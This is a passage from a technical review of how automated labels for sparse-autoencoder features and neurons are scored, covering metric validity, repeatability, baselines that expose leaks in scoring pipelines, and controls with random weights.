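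Researchers can find near misses by looking for features similar to the one they are testing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each label against 50 random inactive passages and then against up to 50 harder ones, in which a feature that writes in a similar direction is active but the tested feature is not. The tested feature must be inactive because similar features are often active together, and a passage that activates both is not a counterexample. The paper also uses two language models, each of which tests the labels the other writes.

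*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a test of whether a label distinguishes its feature from the features most often active on the same text. The scorer is given pairs of passages, one from the labelled feature and one from one of these other features, and rates how well the label fits each passage. The score is the share of pairs in which the labelled feature's passage gets the higher rating.

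The same work suggests a less compute-intensive correction, which divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. In one published set, this would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101. The correction identifies uninformative labels, but it also penalises accurate ones, because if an autoencoder has several features for plural nouns, the label may be right for all of them.

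Near misses also make scores harder to compare between autoencoders. A larger autoencoder tends to have more closely related features, so its near misses are more like the activating examples and its labels are tested on harder cases. Reporting the random and near-miss scores separately makes it easier to tell whether a low score comes from a bad label or a hard test.

### Which metrics notice a wrong label

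Oikarinen and colleagues put 19 evaluation methods into one framework to compare their metrics directly. Each evaluation uses two lists with one entry per input. List a contains the unit's activations, and list c records how far the label's concept is present, according to people, an existing dataset or a model. A metric is a function s(a, c). Evaluations also differ in where c comes from, whether an entry stands for a token or a whole input, and which dataset they use. In this framework, simulation is the correlation between a and a language model's version of c. Asking people whether a label fits the inputs that activate the unit most strongly measures only recall.

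An invented neuron that is active on pets illustrates why recall isn't enough. The test has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
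| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a feature's correct label is "pet", recall gives "animal" the same score as "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same score as "pet". Only IoU scores "pet" higher than every other label.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests of a metric. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the positive entries in the correct list c, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test randomly adds positive entries to c until their number doubles, to imitate a label that is too broad. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units in both tests. It must meet this standard on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

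The next table shows results on real units for ten of the 18 metrics. The last column comes from a separate experiment on units with known concepts and shows how consistently each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Metric | Noticed missing labels | Noticed extra labels | Preferred correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
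| Area under precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| Area under ROC curve | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

The first four metrics pass, as does IoU, which always ranks labels in the same order as F1. Cosine similarity has a separate weakness because adding a constant to every activation changes it. The average precision in purity corresponds to a reversed version of the precision–recall measure. That version passed on real units but narrowly failed one of the theoretical tests, and it scored 0.69 in the last column.

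Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose that a label covers every input on which a unit is active and an equal number on which it isn't, so that half of its predictions are wrong. If p is the share of inputs on which the unit is active, the label's balanced accuracy is

1 − p / (2 × (1 − p))

This approaches 1 as the unit becomes rarer.

| Share of inputs that are active | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
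|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Detection with random negatives has this weakness even though half of its passages are active, because the other half are sampled from ordinary text. If a label fits 95% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is 0.95. But if the unit is active in one passage in 1,000, only about 2% of the passages that fit the label will activate it.

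Correlation is the best metric in the table when the inputs are a random sample and the worst when half of them are top-activating. A researcher who reports "correlation" without describing the sample therefore leaves out the more important fact. Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both of their tests is only a minimum requirement. The tests use correct concept lists, so they don't cover mistakes a language model makes when it applies a label.

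### Whether a score repeats

A metric can pass these tests and still give a feature a different score each time. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this variation for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, changing one part of the process at a time. They used sparse autoencoders for two subject models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger, multilingual Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. Gemini Flash was the scorer in every experiment.

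| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile (mixed text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Draw | Five random sets of 10 passages from the feature's 100 strongest |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini |
| Wording | The original label and three paraphrases |
| Architecture | Three autoencoder designs |

They summarise repeatability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

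ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ_between is the standard deviation of the features' long-run scores, and σ_within is the standard deviation of one feature's score when the conditions change. If these are 0.2 and 0.1, the ICC is 0.04/0.05, or 0.80. If the features are more alike, with a σ_between of 0.05, the same σ_within gives an ICC of 0.20. A low ICC can therefore mean that each feature's score varies a lot across conditions or that the features hardly differ. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.50 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

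In each cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

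Detection was the most stable metric overall, although its stability across corpora and draws was poor. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout. Simulation was robust to rewording, but its ICC across draws was about zero on both models, so a feature's score on one set of passages barely predicted its score on another.

On Pythia, the top ten features by simulation score also changed between draws, with two lists sharing less than one feature on average, about what chance would produce. The top ten by detection score typically kept nine of the same features after a rewording. Choosing the ten best-explained features for steering or closer study from a single draw is therefore largely a matter of luck.

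For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Differences between the labels therefore did not cause the variation, and comparing the labels would not have revealed it. The feature's detection score was 0.65 every time, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it appears. With ten active and ten inactive passages, the score can change only in steps of 0.05, and most features scored within a step or two of one another.

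Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each choice contributed to the total variation. For simulation on Pythia, they report that the draw accounted for 59% and the autoencoder's architecture for less than 7%. Their detailed table gives 50% and 2%, which supports the same conclusion. The four other choices together accounted for more variation than architecture on every metric and for both models. Therefore, if two papers use different passages or corpora, a difference between their average scores is weak evidence that one autoencoder design is better. A comparison within one paper is safer if every design is given the same test.

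### How far the instability generalises

Some of the variation between draws looks like a fault in the procedure. The average simulation scores on Pythia for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, but an average over more than 200 features should vary by only about 0.02 by chance. The averages on Apertus followed almost the same pattern, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, although the model and features were different. Within each draw, something common to all the features must have shifted their scores, perhaps a random seed that picked passages of the same rank, in the same order, for every feature.

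Repeatability would still be poor without the shift. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shift would raise the ICC only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus.

The small tests are a more likely cause. The paper describes simulation as predicting every token, but with the prompt it prints, the simulator gives one number per text. With only ten texts, chance alone gives a correlation a standard deviation of about 0.33, and the spread of scores within each draw was 0.21 to 0.35. All ten texts also came from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly, which leaves little difference in activation to predict. Choi and colleagues used 25 passages per neuron and a simulator that did predict every token, and they found that scores on two separate sets were highly correlated. The near-zero ICC is a reason to distrust small tests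 on strongly activating passages, but it may not apply to simulation in general.

The fuzzing result also needs caution because average fuzzing scores in this study were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above guessing. Paulo and colleagues obtained medians of about 0.75 with many more passages. If the scorer can hardly do the test, its scores will rank features mostly by chance. A score's correlation with any independent measure can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If the errors in the fuzzing scores and the human ratings were independent, the correlation of 0.69 implies that fuzzing in Paulo and colleagues' work had a reliability of at least 0.69², or about 0.48. Researchers who use fuzzing should check that their version scores well above 0.5 before they compare features with it.

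Averaging over several draws helps if a single draw carries some information. When one draw has reliability ρ, the average of m draws has reliability

mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Ten draws would raise the reliability of detection from 0.18 to 0.68 on Pythia and from 0.07 to 0.43 on Apertus. They would barely improve a score whose reliability starts near zero.

### Repeatable scores and valid scores

Van der Ben and colleagues studied whether a test gives the same answer again (repeatability), not whether the answer is right (validity). A valid measure of a single feature must be repeatable, but a repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. With random negatives, for example, the label "musical instruments" would get a perfect detection score for feature 4127 on draw after draw, although the feature doesn't activate on trumpets or drums. The study's most stable metric was detection graded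 by the area under the ROC curve, a measure that failed the extra-labels test. None of these four scores tests a unit's effect on the model's output, because that requires an intervention.

A label's score can differ between corpora because the feature behaves differently in each. Feature 4127 might be active on violins in music reviews and on "a string of burglaries" in police reports. If the label "string instruments" scores 0.95 on every draw of reviews and 0.55 on every draw of reports, the gap reflects a real property of the feature, and the label needs a note about where it holds. If scores on reviews alone range from 0.55 to 0.95, a gap between one draw of reviews and one of reports isn't evidence that the corpora differ.

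The corpus experiment could not separate these cases, because the explainer wrote a new label for each corpus. One Pythia feature had a simulation score of 0.81 on the Pile, where its label was about descriptions of products and services, and 0.44 on Wikipedia, where its label was about disclosures and directives. The feature may behave differently on Wikipedia, the second label may be worse, or the draw may have been unlucky. Scoring both labels on several draws from both corpora would distinguish these explanations. Van der Ben and colleagues note that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, so specialised features probably don't account for all the variation.

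### What to report with a score

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation on several random draws before comparing autoencoders. They treat an ICC below 0.50 as a warning about the metric, and lists of top features that overlap at less than twice the chance level as a warning about picking individual features. They also propose a minimum list of details to publish.

| Item | What to report |
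|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | Number of active passages and how the researcher chose them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw stated as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | The ICC, the overlap between top-feature lists, or both |

The list leaves out the scorer. The study never varied it, but Choi and colleagues found that changing the simulator moved scores by more than 0.2. The list also omits the source of the negatives and the grading rule, either of which can change the score of an overly broad label from 1.00 to 0.50.

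## Baselines that a score must beat

A fuzzing score of 0.84 is well above the 0.5 that guessing gives, but a rule that doesn't use the label might also reach 0.84 on the same items, and so might a label from another feature. Researchers use three kinds of control to find out where a score comes from.

| Control | What the researcher changes | What a high control score means |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation-free rule | Replaces the scorer with a rule that uses only the layout of the items | The items give away their answers |
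| Shuffled label | Gives the scorer another unit's label | The scorer doesn't need the right label |
| Random weights | Randomises the subject model or the autoencoder and labels its units afresh | Units can be easy to label without that training |

The rule and shuffled-label baselines test whether a score is evidence about the label. A baseline with random weights is also needed to check that a good label is evidence about the subject model. For example, if a feature of an untrained network is active only on "violin", the label "the word 'violin'" is correct and deserves a high score, even though the network has learned nothing.

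### Counting the marks

Chen looked for rules that don't use the explanation in four public sets of scoring data or software. One was Neuronpedia, which stores scorers' answers from past fuzzing runs. Chen took 500 random features of a GPT-2 Small autoencoder, which had 1,001 stored runs by language models. A typical run has 20 passages in which the feature is active and five in which it isn't. Each passage is 17 tokens long and has some tokens marked.

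In an active passage, the scoring code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In an inactive passage, it marks n tokens at random positions, where n is the average number of active tokens in the run's active passages, rounded up. That average includes active tokens below the 30% threshold, so inactive passages had more marks on average (3.6) than active ones (1.9).

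In the stored run for feature 24047, every active passage has one mark and every inactive passage has two. An example with invented activations shows how the code can produce this pattern.

| Passage | Activations above zero | Active tokens | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, 12 of 20 | 10 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Active, 8 of 20 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Inactive, 5 of 5 | none | 0 | 2 |

The token with an activation of 2 gets no mark because 2 is below 30% of 10, but it still counts as active. The average number of active tokens is 32/20, or 1.6, which rounds up to 2. The rule "answer no if the passage has two marks" then gets all 25 items right, and it would do so even if the label were "legal contracts", because the rule doesn't use the label.

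Over all 1,001 runs, this counting rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label and the text. The rule made no errors on inactive passages and missed only the active passages that had n marks, about 6% of them, so its balanced accuracy was about (1 + 0.94)/2, or 0.97.

The counting rule has an unfair advantage because it uses n and the scorers don't. Chen therefore tried rules that use only the visible marks. Answering "yes" when a passage has fewer marks than the run's highest count scored 0.905, and answering "yes" when the marked tokens form one unbroken span scored 0.924. Chen had found both rules after looking at the data, so their scores could have been luck. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, the rules scored 0.902 and 0.913, and the language models scored 0.844.

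Another plausible rule, answering "yes" when a passage's count differs from the run's most common count, scored only 0.173, because most passages in a run are active and the most common count is usually theirs. The results for a second subject model, Gemma-2-2B, were less clear. The counting rule scored 0.981 against the scorers' 0.794, but the two rules that don't use n scored 0.837 and 0.730. With only 27 runs from 12 features, neither of those two rules had a statistically clear difference from the scorers.

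The best possible rule of this kind has a balanced accuracy of

½ × (1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between active and inactive passages in how often any statement about their marks is true. For example, if 90% of active passages and 20% of inactive ones have a single mark and all the others have two, TV is 0.7 and the best rule scores 0.85. If the marks follow the same distribution in both kinds of passage, TV is 0 and no rule can beat 0.5 on average.

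Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. As a check, Chen ran a published version of the scoring code on all 2,030 stored runs in the study. The code produced the same marks as Chen's reconstruction on all 50,699 items and reproduced the stored order of the items in every run. Neuronpedia may have used a different version of the code, but an error large enough to explain the results is unlikely.

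The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's labelling package, has a similar flaw. It always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in an inactive passage, while only 4.3% of active passages in Chen's test had a mark there. A rule that answers "yes" unless the 25th token is marked scored 0.978. SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, uses detection, which doesn't mark tokens. None of these flaws would have made the scores unstable when van der Ben and colleagues varied the pipeline settings, because a cue that is always present adds no variation.

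### The position of the peak

Neuronpedia's passages for GPT-2 Small also leak the position of the strongest activation. The code cuts each active passage to put that activation in the middle, and in 91.3% of these passages it falls on the ninth of the 17 tokens. A simulator can therefore ignore the words and predict 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest. Chen found that this rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

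Its score depends on only four quantities:

r = (μ_c − μ_o) × √(π(1 − π)) / σ_a

Here μ_c is the average activation of the middle tokens, μ_o is the average activation of the other tokens, π is the share of tokens in the middle, and σ_a is the standard deviation of all activations. If the middle token has an activation of 10 in 20 passages and 0 in the other five, and every other token has an activation of 0, then μ_c is 8, μ_o is 0, π is 1/17 and σ_a is 2.12, so the rule scores 0.89. Real features score lower because their activations vary in strength and spread to neighbouring tokens.

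The middle token also reveals the answers in fuzzing. It is almost always marked in active passages, but almost never in inactive ones, where the code resets its random number generator to the same seed each time and so marks the same positions. Answering "yes" when the middle token is marked scored 0.979, and would still score 0.880 if the code drew new positions for the inactive passages.

The stored Gemma runs use 127-token passages in which the peak can be anywhere. On those, predicting a peak in the middle scored 0.003.

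### Passage order and the two parts of a correlation

OpenAI's 2023 simulation data mixes top-activating passages with random ones, so a simulator can raise its score just by telling the two groups apart. Chen measured how large this gain could be for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. An oracle that predicted each passage's true average activation for every token in it scored 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations of the same neurons scored 0.160.

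The oracle gives the highest score that any method can reach without distinguishing between the tokens of a passage, but it isn't a practical rule because it uses the true activations. A simpler rule uses the order of OpenAI's files, which list the five top-activating passages first. Predicting 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 could not have used this cue, because it did not see the order of the files.

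A correlation over several passages splits exactly into a within-passage part and a between-passage part:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

The within-passage correlation, r_w, is the correlation between activations and predictions after subtracting each passage's average from both. r_b is the correlation between the passages' average activations and average predictions. η² is the share of the variance in activations due to differences between passage averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

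To illustrate the split with the earlier recipe example, suppose a feature is active on the nouns in five recipes and inactive in five random passages, and half the tokens in every passage are nouns. A third of the variance in activations is then between passages, so η is 0.58. The table shows the score each of three labels would get if the simulator followed it exactly.

| Label | Within passages | Between passages | Total |
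|---|---|---|---|
| "recipes" | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| "nouns" | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| "nouns in recipes" | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

"Recipes" and "nouns" have the same total, although "recipes" identifies only the right passages and "nouns" only the right kind of word. Chen points out that credit between passages is legitimate, since a label that correctly names the topic earns it. But the total doesn't show which kind of credit a label received.

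The split changed how Chen interpreted a comparison between two simulators. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, scored 0.197 on the 400 neurons using GPT-4's labels, 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from differences between passages and only 0.010 from choosing the right tokens within them, and Jev had no lead when the simulators were compared by rank correlation.

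### A pass condition

Chen's criterion requires the scorer to beat the best explanation-free rule on the same items when it is given the real label, and not to beat that rule when it is given a shuffled label.

The table applies these conditions to some of Chen's results. The natural windows, described below, are a new test set that Chen built to remove the position cue.

| Test and scorer | Best rule tried | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
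|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, stored scorers | 0.979 | 0.838 | – |
| OpenAI neurons, Jev | 0.227 | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Natural windows, Jev | 0.015 | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Natural windows, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.015 | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Only Jev on the natural windows strictly passes. Llama fails because its shuffled score is 0.004 too high, which could easily be chance. The test therefore needs a margin of error, which the formal condition lacks.

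A shuffled label is not a sufficient baseline by itself. When Chen changed nothing but the label, Jev's score on the OpenAI neurons fell from 0.197 to 0.017. Jev must therefore have been using the labels, but the drop doesn't show that they were informative. Suppose that a fuzzing scorer receives the label "nouns" and that every marked token in the test is a noun. The label can't separate the items, but the scorer may still get them all right by counting the marks. Given the shuffled label "legal contracts", the same scorer answers "no" to every item because nothing fits, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The label "nouns" would then beat the shuffled label by a wide margin despite being useless. Comparing its score with that of the counting rule would show that the items could be solved without the label.

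A label can fail the test even if it is correct and the scorer used no cue. If a rule scores 0.979, even an excellent scorer with a perfect label may score lower. The researcher then needs better test items before drawing any conclusion about the label.

Explanation-free rules, as Chen defines them, use neither the label nor the passage, so they can't detect a scorer that has learned which words tend to activate features in general. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from labels and Neuronpedia passages, and it scored 0.526 on 100 new features. The same model trained with blank labels scored 0.438, which is 83% of that. This supports the earlier concern that a trained simulator can get much of its score without using the label. When given shuffled labels, the model trained with labels kept 31% of its score, while Jev, whose training data are not public, kept 6%.

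### Scores without the cues

Language models do not necessarily use a cue just because a simple rule based on it works. Chen tested this by giving each inactive passage the marks of an active passage of the same length. The counting and middle-token rules fell to 0.499 and 0.494. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models behind the stored runs, scored 0.861 on the original items. Its score changed by −0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.005 to 0.003), so it had evidently not been counting marks. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher without the cues, although a quarter of its responses were unusable.

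The stored answers are consistent with the earlier evidence on counting, but not on position. Neither of the two main scorers was less likely to accept an active passage when it had the number of marks typical of inactive ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an active passage when the middle token was unmarked. For Llama, the difference was under four points and could be due to chance. Gemini may therefore have been using the position of the marks. Passages with an off-centre peak may also be harder to judge, but Llama had little trouble with the same passages.

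Chen also found no proof that the cues had distorted published rankings. Paulo and colleagues had reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a large autoencoder and 0.73 for a smaller one. Removing the mark cues changed the gap between the two by only 0.004. But Chen's test with Llama had not reproduced the published ranking even with the cues in place, so the small change is weak support for the original result.

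A preregistered test of 49 features compared Jev's scores on Neuronpedia passages with its scores on the natural windows. The two rankings of features had a correlation of 0.732. The Neuronpedia ranking had a lower correlation, 0.512, with the ranking produced by always predicting a peak in the middle. Chen concluded that harm to the ranking was "not shown", but the test may not be sensitive enough to detect it. When Chen planted a position cue in clean passages, scores rose but the ranking hardly changed, so Chen did not establish whether the test could detect a distorted ranking.

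The natural windows give the strongest evidence that scorers can use labels. For each feature, Chen took five passages of 64 tokens in which the feature was active, placing the peak at a random position, and five random passages. Always predicting a peak in the middle scored 0.003, and always predicting it at the best fixed position scored 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the real label did better for 46 of the 49 features. Most of Jev's score with real labels (0.285 of the 0.331) came from within passages, so Jev was mostly picking out the right tokens.

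On Neuronpedia passages, Jev scored 0.478 for the same features. Its 0.331 on the natural windows is lower but better evidence, because predicting the middle token scores about 0.72 on the Neuronpedia passages and almost nothing on the natural windows. The missing cue does not explain the drop, however. In a separate experiment, Chen varied the length and centring of the passages independently. Shorter passages raised Jev's score by 0.084, and centring the peak lowered it by 0.006.

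### Four checks for a scoring pipeline

Chen recommends four checks for anyone who publishes label scores.

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Report the best explanation-free rule beside every score | Readers can see how much of the score the items give away |
| Cut passages at random positions, and include the start token when computing activations | The peak's position carries no information, and the activations are right |
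| Choose marks for inactive passages from the same distribution as for active ones | Counting or locating marks doesn't help |
| Report the within-passage part of a simulation score | Readers can see whether the label identifies tokens or only topics |

The start token is a special token at the beginning of a text. Language models often process the first position unusually, and without a start token, the first real word takes that position. When Chen left the start token out, the first word's vector was about 29 times as long as a typical one and received most of the autoencoder's activation. For the same passages, the median correlation with Neuronpedia's activations was 0.082 without the token and 0.978 with it. A researcher who omitted the token would be testing labels against the wrong activations.

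These checks remove only the cues that someone has thought of. They could miss, for example, that inactive passages come from a different website or have odd punctuation. Training a simple classifier on the passages, without the labels, would help find cues in the text that layout rules miss.

### Subject models with random weights

If a score passes all of these tests, the label describes the feature well, but the feature may still have little to do with what the subject model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of the models.

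| Version | What it keeps from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| Randomised | The mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Randomised except embeddings | The same, plus the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output |
| Untrained | Only the architecture, with the weights as they were before training |
| Noise control | All the weights except the input vectors, with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token |

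The noise control removes any stable connection between a word and its vector, so labels should fail on it. In the other random versions, a word such as "small" still has the same input vector each time it occurs.

For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues picked 100 random features, had Llama 3.1 70B write and test the labels, and scored fuzzing by the area under the ROC curve. On the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer models also found a clear difference.

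The label scores also barely depended on the autoencoder's quality. On the 1-billion-parameter model, much smaller autoencoders with only four features active at a time were clearly worse at reconstructing the activations, but their labels scored about as well.

The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

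H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is token t's share of the feature's total activation in the top-activating examples. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models, it stayed low, because most features responded to one token or a few. Only the trained models had features that were spread over many tokens and still had high-scoring labels.

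The published examples include an overly broad label that the average score does not reveal. In one randomised model, a feature's strongest activations were all on the word "small", in passages about dogs, software and sizes, but the explainer's label was about adjectives describing size. Fuzzing with random inactive passages would rarely expose this error, since few of those passages would have "large" or "tiny" marked.

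For trained models, one easy baseline is to score the label "the word X", where X is the token with the largest share of the feature's activation. If "the word 'small'" scores as well as a label about size, the test gives no evidence that the feature represents anything more abstract than a word.

### Autoencoders with random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the trained subject model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder weights determine when each feature is active, and its decoder weights hold the direction that each active feature adds to the rebuilt vector. One baseline fixed the decoder at random values, and another fixed the encoder at random values. The third, called soft-frozen, let the decoder train but kept each direction within about 37 degrees of its random start (a cosine similarity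 of at least 0.8).

Each version was trained on 500 million tokens, mainly using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 random features per version from up to 15 top-activating passages. A separate instance of the model then judged 50 active and 50 random inactive passages for each label. The table also includes three other common measures.

| Autoencoder | Label accuracy | Variance explained | Concept found by one feature | Causal editing |
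|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | about 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The next column shows how accurately one feature's activation identifies a property such as sentiment. Causal editing measures whether changing features alters one fact in the model's output without altering others.

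Korznikov and colleagues report summary label scores of 0.87 for their baselines and 0.90 for full training. They conclude that high scores don't guarantee that an autoencoder has found meaningful directions. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of the 73,728 random starting directions lies within 37 degrees of a given target is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The soft-frozen autoencoder therefore could not have turned its directions towards the model's true features unless those features happened to be nearby. The finding resembles the BERT result, in which random directions yielded as many apparent patterns as coordinates did.

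The near-tie between the two averages is evidence that label scores are insensitive to the decoder's directions, but not that a completely random autoencoder would do as well. A label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder is trained in full in the soft-frozen version. Shi and colleagues note that the parts they left free still learned from the data. When they fixed the encoder instead, so that training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder, labels were much worse.

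The label scores also come from a single training run, and even repeating an evaluation on the same autoencoder can give a different score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found that several common measures vary more between repeats than researchers had assumed, so the gap of 0.03 could be somewhat larger or smaller. Even if training adds 0.03, a reader who sees only the 0.90 would probably credit training with much more.

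The team's synthetic experiment shows more directly that an autoencoder can score well while learning the wrong features. They generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. When some directions were much more common than others, all four explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all from among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Real activations have correlations that this data lacked, so these percentages may not hold for language models.

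Other tests do separate trained autoencoders from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on the indirect-object task in which a decoder frozen at random values gave much worse control over the model's answer.

### Structure carried over from the input

Some researchers reply that finding interpretable features in a random network need not be a failure of the method, because text has structure before any network processes it. Words such as "violin" are rare, and each occurs in particular contexts. If the input vectors encode many such rare properties, a random network may pass them on in a form that an autoencoder can recover.

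Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model. Let z be a list of sparse properties and D a matrix whose columns are their directions, so that the input vector is x = Dz. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The properties z are unchanged, but their directions are now the columns of WD instead of the columns of D. An autoencoder trained on Wx could still find a "violin" feature if the input contained one.

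Real networks also have non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks. The outputs were still easy to describe with a few active features, in some cases easier than the inputs. Even structureless Gaussian noise became more compressible after passing through a network. Random networks may therefore create some of the apparent structure as well as preserve it. The team does not settle which effect explains its main results.

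A commenter on the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results for random networks, citing Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers, but attributes them partly to the labelling pipeline. The commenter also finds it unsurprising that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model. Both points are compatible with the experiments. Testing labels on random inactive passages makes single-word features look very good, and random networks have many such features.

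The reply is a sound defence of the labels, since "the word 'small'" may be a true description of a feature in a random network. But it doesn't show that a high average score means a model has learned concepts. If the input alone can produce the score, a researcher needs other evidence that the model computed something.

The random baseline scores far lower in chess. A model that reads a list of moves has to compute where the pieces are, because the moves don't state the full position. Shi and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on a chess model with autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model of the same architecture. On a measure of how well single features identify properties of the board, the chess model scored 0.48 and the random model 0.11. On reconstructing the board from the features, they scored 0.85 and 0.01. The test could separate the models because most of its answers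 were not visible in the input. The control was less useful when the test included pieces still on their starting squares, which are easy to guess. Including them raised the reconstruction score at an early layer from 0.01 to 0.52.

### Matching the baseline to the claim

Recent studies increasingly report baselines, but beating a baseline supports only the claim it was chosen to test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model in which only a few neurons in each group can be active at once. Labels for 100 of its neurons had an average accuracy of 0.866 on held-out passages, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.605 for one with the same prediction error. These comparisons support the claim that sparsity makes neurons easier to label. To claim that the labels reflect what the model learned, a researcher would also need to test a sparse model with random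 weights.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies a baseline to each weight instead of to the average. It counts a weight as interpretable only if its score on held-out text passes a threshold and is confidently above the score of a "not-interpretable" baseline. In models with few non-zero weights, 85% to 90% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between weights, compared with barely half in an ordinary pretrained model. Much of the ordinary model's apparent interpretability disappeared once weights could no longer pass because of a lucky sample of text.

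## Testing a label on new text and by intervention

Simulation, detection and fuzzing test a label on passages from a corpus, so they can reveal a mistake in the label only if the corpus contains text that exposes it. A researcher can instead have a language model write new text from the label alone and check whether that text activates the unit. To test whether the label correctly describes the unit's causal effect, the researcher can amplify or suppress the unit and check whether the subject model's output changes as the label implies.

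### Writing text from the label

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) used a simple version of the test on generated text. For each label, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The team recorded the unit's highest activation in each sentence. A label passed if the average was higher for the first five sentences than for the other five.

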